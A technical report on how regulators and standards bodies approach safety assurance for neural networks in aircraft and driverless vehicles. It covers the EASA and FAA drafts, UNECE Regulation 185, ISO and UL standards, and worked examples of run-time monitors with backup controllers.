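EASA asks for a numerical bound, but even a good bound may be weak evidence of safety. Suppose a network makes no mistakes on 100,000 independent test pictures. By the formula for failure-free records, its error rate is below 3 in 100,000 with 95% confidence. A camera that takes ten pictures a second produces 36,000 an hour, so the bound allows about one error per hour of flight. It also assumes that the pictures in service come from the same mix of conditions as the test pictures.

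Whether one wrong picture an hour is acceptable depends on the aircraft, so the bound alone doesn't determine it. The SAE and EUROCAE presentation describes safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". That is true only if the thresholds are derived from the system, which was not done for SMIRK's 93% target.

At the system level, the drafts leave the traditional safety assessment largely unchanged. Developers still have to work out the effect of each failure. EASA suggests that authorities ask, among other things, how the evidence about the model is linked to the safety assessment, a link that is difficult to establish for a perception network.

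### Limits and status in autumn 2026

The draft standard excludes the most critical functions, which limits the damage that a weak link could do. Its first issue covers only functions that the safety assessment places at level C or D. EASA will also initially accept no network at level A or B. A network whose error could by itself destroy an aircraft therefore has no agreed route to approval.

The first issue also covers only supervised learning, in which developers train a network on examples with known right answers. It leaves out the racing car's controllers, which learned by trial and reward. Developers have no right answers against which to measure such a network's error rate, so learning assurance in its present form fits these networks badly, and the holistic argument is a more natural choice.

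None of these texts has become a finished rule.

- ARP6983/ED-324 drew about 1,800 comments in its first SAE ballot, which ended in April 2025. The committee then aimed to publish it in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the web page of the working group, still listed it as a draft in October 2026, with a target of 31 December. A study of what reinforcement learning would require has a target of June 2027.
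- EASA published its first proposed rules, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, in response to the European Union's AI Act. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not yet published its responses in September. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to individual parts of aviation.
- In June 2026, EASA also released a new draft of its guidance for comment. It adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate with little or no human intervention.
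- The FAA decides case by case, through documents called issue papers in which it and the applicant agree on what evidence will count.

The best-documented FAA case is a small network from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. Its design assurance level is D because the pilot can ignore the advice. Collins described the network's operating conditions, training data and test results, and agreed with the FAA on a way to show compliance.

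This case is a weak test of the objection that networks cannot be specified. The network replaces a conventional algorithm that needed too much computation. Collins could presumably still run that algorithm on any input to find the right answer, much as engineers could compare the ACAS Xu networks with their table. Engineers have no such reference for checking a network that finds a runway in a camera image.

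### Road rules start from the whole vehicle

The main new rule for road vehicles starts with the whole system rather than its components. On 24 June 2026, the United Nations body that harmonises vehicle rules adopted Regulation 185, the first international regulation for driverless vehicles. It requires manufacturers to show that the automated driving system poses no unreasonable risk (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The regulation covers vehicles from light four-wheelers to buses and lorries.

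A companion global technical regulation went to the same June session. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), an entry in a database of vehicle rules, the proposal requires manufacturers to present a safety case showing that the system can "safely perform the entire Dynamic Driving Task", meaning all the steering, braking and watching of the road that a driver does from moment to moment. Manufacturers must also test the system in simulation, on a track and on real roads, run a safety management system, and monitor the vehicles after sale.

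The claim concerns the whole vehicle, so it does not require a manufacturer to write a specification for a network. According to a meeting report on GlobalAutoRegs, a Japanese official who co-chaired the drafting group said that the texts rely more on the safety case, the management system and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests. The regulators therefore did not replace network targets with a driving test. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's commentary, also notes that the draft prescribes no single measure of performance.

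Letting manufacturers choose how to argue for safety shifts the difficulty to the assessor. One manufacturer may rely on tests of each component and another on millions of simulated miles, and the authority has to judge both. Draft guidance therefore addresses the credibility of simulations, which is the same thing as the model-validity claim. Monitoring after sale helps with faults that appear only on the road, like the one in Waymo's school-bus release.

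Three voluntary standards help manufacturers build such a case, and they divide the work between the two arguments.

| Standard | What it asks for | Argument that it favours |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Evidence that the intended function is acceptably safe in both known and unknown hazardous scenarios | Mostly holistic |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Safety requirements for the AI system, derived from those for the vehicle, and an argument that it meets them | Component-level |
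| UL 4600 (2020) | A safety case for the complete autonomous product, with machine learning as one of its topics | Holistic at the top, open below |

ISO 21448 covers accidents that happen without any component failing, such as a crash caused by a camera system that works as designed but mistakes a white lorry for the sky. Because the standard treats a gap in the specification as a possible cause of harm, developers have to do more than show that every component met its requirements. They also have to search for scenarios that nobody had thought of, and argue that few dangerous ones remain.

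ISO/PAS 8800 comes closest to the aviation drafts. Under it, developers derive requirements for the AI system, state the range of inputs for which those requirements hold, choose the data accordingly and collect evidence that the trained system complies. The objection to the aviation texts also applies to ISO/PAS 8800, which addresses it the same way, by using measurable targets in place of an exact description. ISO/PAS 8800 suits a pedestrian detector better than an end-to-end driving network.

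UL 4600 lists many subjects that a safety case has to address, but the developer chooses the technical evidence and decides how much risk is acceptable. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the committee behind the aviation standard drew on both UL 4600 and AMLAS.

### Guarding a network that nobody trusts

A third approach, *run-time assurance*, allows the network to produce any output, as long as a simpler program can take over before anything goes wrong. This avoids both the specification and the proof. It needs a monitor that detects when to intervene and a backup controller that then keeps the system safe.

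Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) argue in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* that testing is not enough for a critical system, because an assessor has to know how the system works, how it fails and why it has the properties it needs. They say engineers can know this about conventional software but not about a trained network. They would therefore treat the network as an untrusted black box and have something outside it check its outputs while it runs. They want regulators to require such safeguards in high-risk applications, along with designs that separate components and prevent any single failure from causing an accident.

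Theirs is a position paper and reports no experiment, but its logic is easy to write in the form of the earlier rules.

```
the monitor passes a command only if the backup
  could still keep the system safe afterwards
the backup keeps the system safe from every such state
-------------------------------------------------------
M(N with monitor and backup) is safe, for every network N
```

The system must also start in a state from which the backup can keep it safe. The safety proof no longer needs a specification of the network because its conclusion holds for every network N, so retraining the network doesn't invalidate the proof.

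In the lane example from the first section, the dangerous network is N(x) = −3x. The monitor calculates the next position, x + N(x), and passes the network's correction if the vehicle would stay between −1 and 1. Otherwise the backup applies −0.5x. A vehicle that starts at 0.1 moves to −0.2, 0.4 and −0.8, as before. The network would next send it to 1.6, so the monitor rejects the correction and the backup moves the vehicle to −0.4. From there the network sends it to 0.8, the backup brings it to 0.4, and the network returns it to −0.8.

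The vehicle swings across the lane forever but never leaves it. The monitor checks that |x + N(x)| ≤ 1, which is the weakest specification found in the first section. It checks this only for the positions that occur, whereas a solver would have to check it for every x before the vehicle drives.

In most systems, the switch must happen well before the danger. The car in the pedestrian example is driving at 20 m/s, and its brakes slow it at 8 m/s² after a 0.3-second delay. The monitor checks ten times a second, and the network might accelerate the car at up to 3 m/s² until the next check.

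```
travel until the next check     20 × 0.1 + 3 × 0.1² / 2   =  2.0 m
speed at the next check         20 + 3 × 0.1              = 20.3 m/s
travel during the delay         20.3 × 0.3                =  6.1 m
braking distance                20.3² / (2 × 8)           = 25.8 m
switch if the obstacle is nearer than                       33.9 m
```

At 34 metres, the network may keep control for another tenth of a second, whatever it does. At 33 metres, the backup has to brake at once, and it can still stop the car because stopping from 20 m/s takes 31 metres. A monitor that waited until 30 metres would intervene too late.

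### What the monitor has to see

The calculation assumes that the monitor measures the distance exactly. If the measurement can be wrong by up to 5 metres, the limit has to rise to about 39 metres. No margin helps if the monitor doesn't detect the pedestrian. For the lane-keeping vehicle, a separate position sensor might be enough, but detecting a pedestrian usually takes a camera and a neural network.

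Bloomfield and Rushby concede that perception is difficult without AI, so the guard may need to use AI too, provided that it differs from the main system. Two networks trained on similar images may well miss the same people in the same lighting, so the developer then has to show how often the guard and the main network fail together. This again requires a specification for a perception network.

A monitor can also do harm by intervening. SMIRK's check for unfamiliar objects rejected correct detections of the construction worker. A monitor that brakes unnecessarily on a busy road can cause a rear-end collision, and the owner will want to switch it off if it intervenes constantly.

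### What the backup has to be able to do

The second premise depends on the plant. The backup, −0.5x, is the controller that a steady crosswind of 0.6 pushed out of the lane in the first section, so it would fail in that wind even if the monitor handed over at the centre of the lane. A backup that applies −x would hold the vehicle at 0.6. The developer has to choose a backup for the worst conditions in the operating range.

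A car can often stop, although stopping on a railway crossing or in a fast lane is dangerous. An aircraft in flight has no equivalent fallback. In the head-on encounters that Clavière and colleagues analysed, no turn could prevent a near mid-air collision once the intruder was within 8,000 feet. A monitor would have to act before then, which requires a longer-range sensor.

Where such a backup exists, it could help developers use networks in functions that would otherwise require more than level C. ARP4754 allows developers to hold one of two independent items to level C, even where their joint failure would be catastrophic, as long as the other meets level A. The monitor and backup are conventional software and could meet level A under DO-178C. It is uncertain whether EASA would accept this for a network. Bezzecchi and colleagues say that EASA does not lower the required level merely because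 a network is a small part of a larger system, but an independent safeguard is a better reason to lower it.

### Who answers for which part

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), by researchers at the University of York, where AMLAS was also developed, takes a whole-system position. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. Harm depends on where people use a system, who uses it and what it is connected to, so the safety case has to cover the system in its setting. It also has to weigh safety against other concerns such as privacy and fairness. On this view, a network cannot be judged safe in isolation. The mistake by Waymo's remote assistant supports this view because the assistant was not part of any network.

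Whoever is responsible for a whole-system safety case needs to know the whole system, and suppliers usually don't. For example, Collins's agreement with the FAA on its altitude network applies to several technical standard orders, which set minimum standards for a type of equipment separately from its installation in a particular aircraft. The supplier may not know which aircraft will carry the equipment, so it can only promise what the equipment will do under stated conditions. The aircraft maker has to show that this is enough.

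A written requirement also helps settle who made a mistake. Suppose a supplier promises a detector that recognises every pedestrian in at least one of 15 frames, which is sufficient on a dry road, but the car maker sells the car for use on wet roads, where it can tolerate only two misses. If the detector misses eight frames and the car hits someone, the supplier has kept its promise and the car maker's assumption about braking was wrong. If the detector misses all 15, the supplier is at fault. With only a whole-system test, the two companies would know that the car failed but could still dispute why.

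The York position allows for this, because it uses AMLAS for the machine-learning part of the larger case. The UN regulation makes the vehicle's manufacturer responsible for a fault that arises from the interaction of components that each meet their requirements, as probably happened with Waymo's new predictions and its old rule about blocking buses. A car maker that buys its driving software will therefore need enough information from the supplier to defend a safety case for it.
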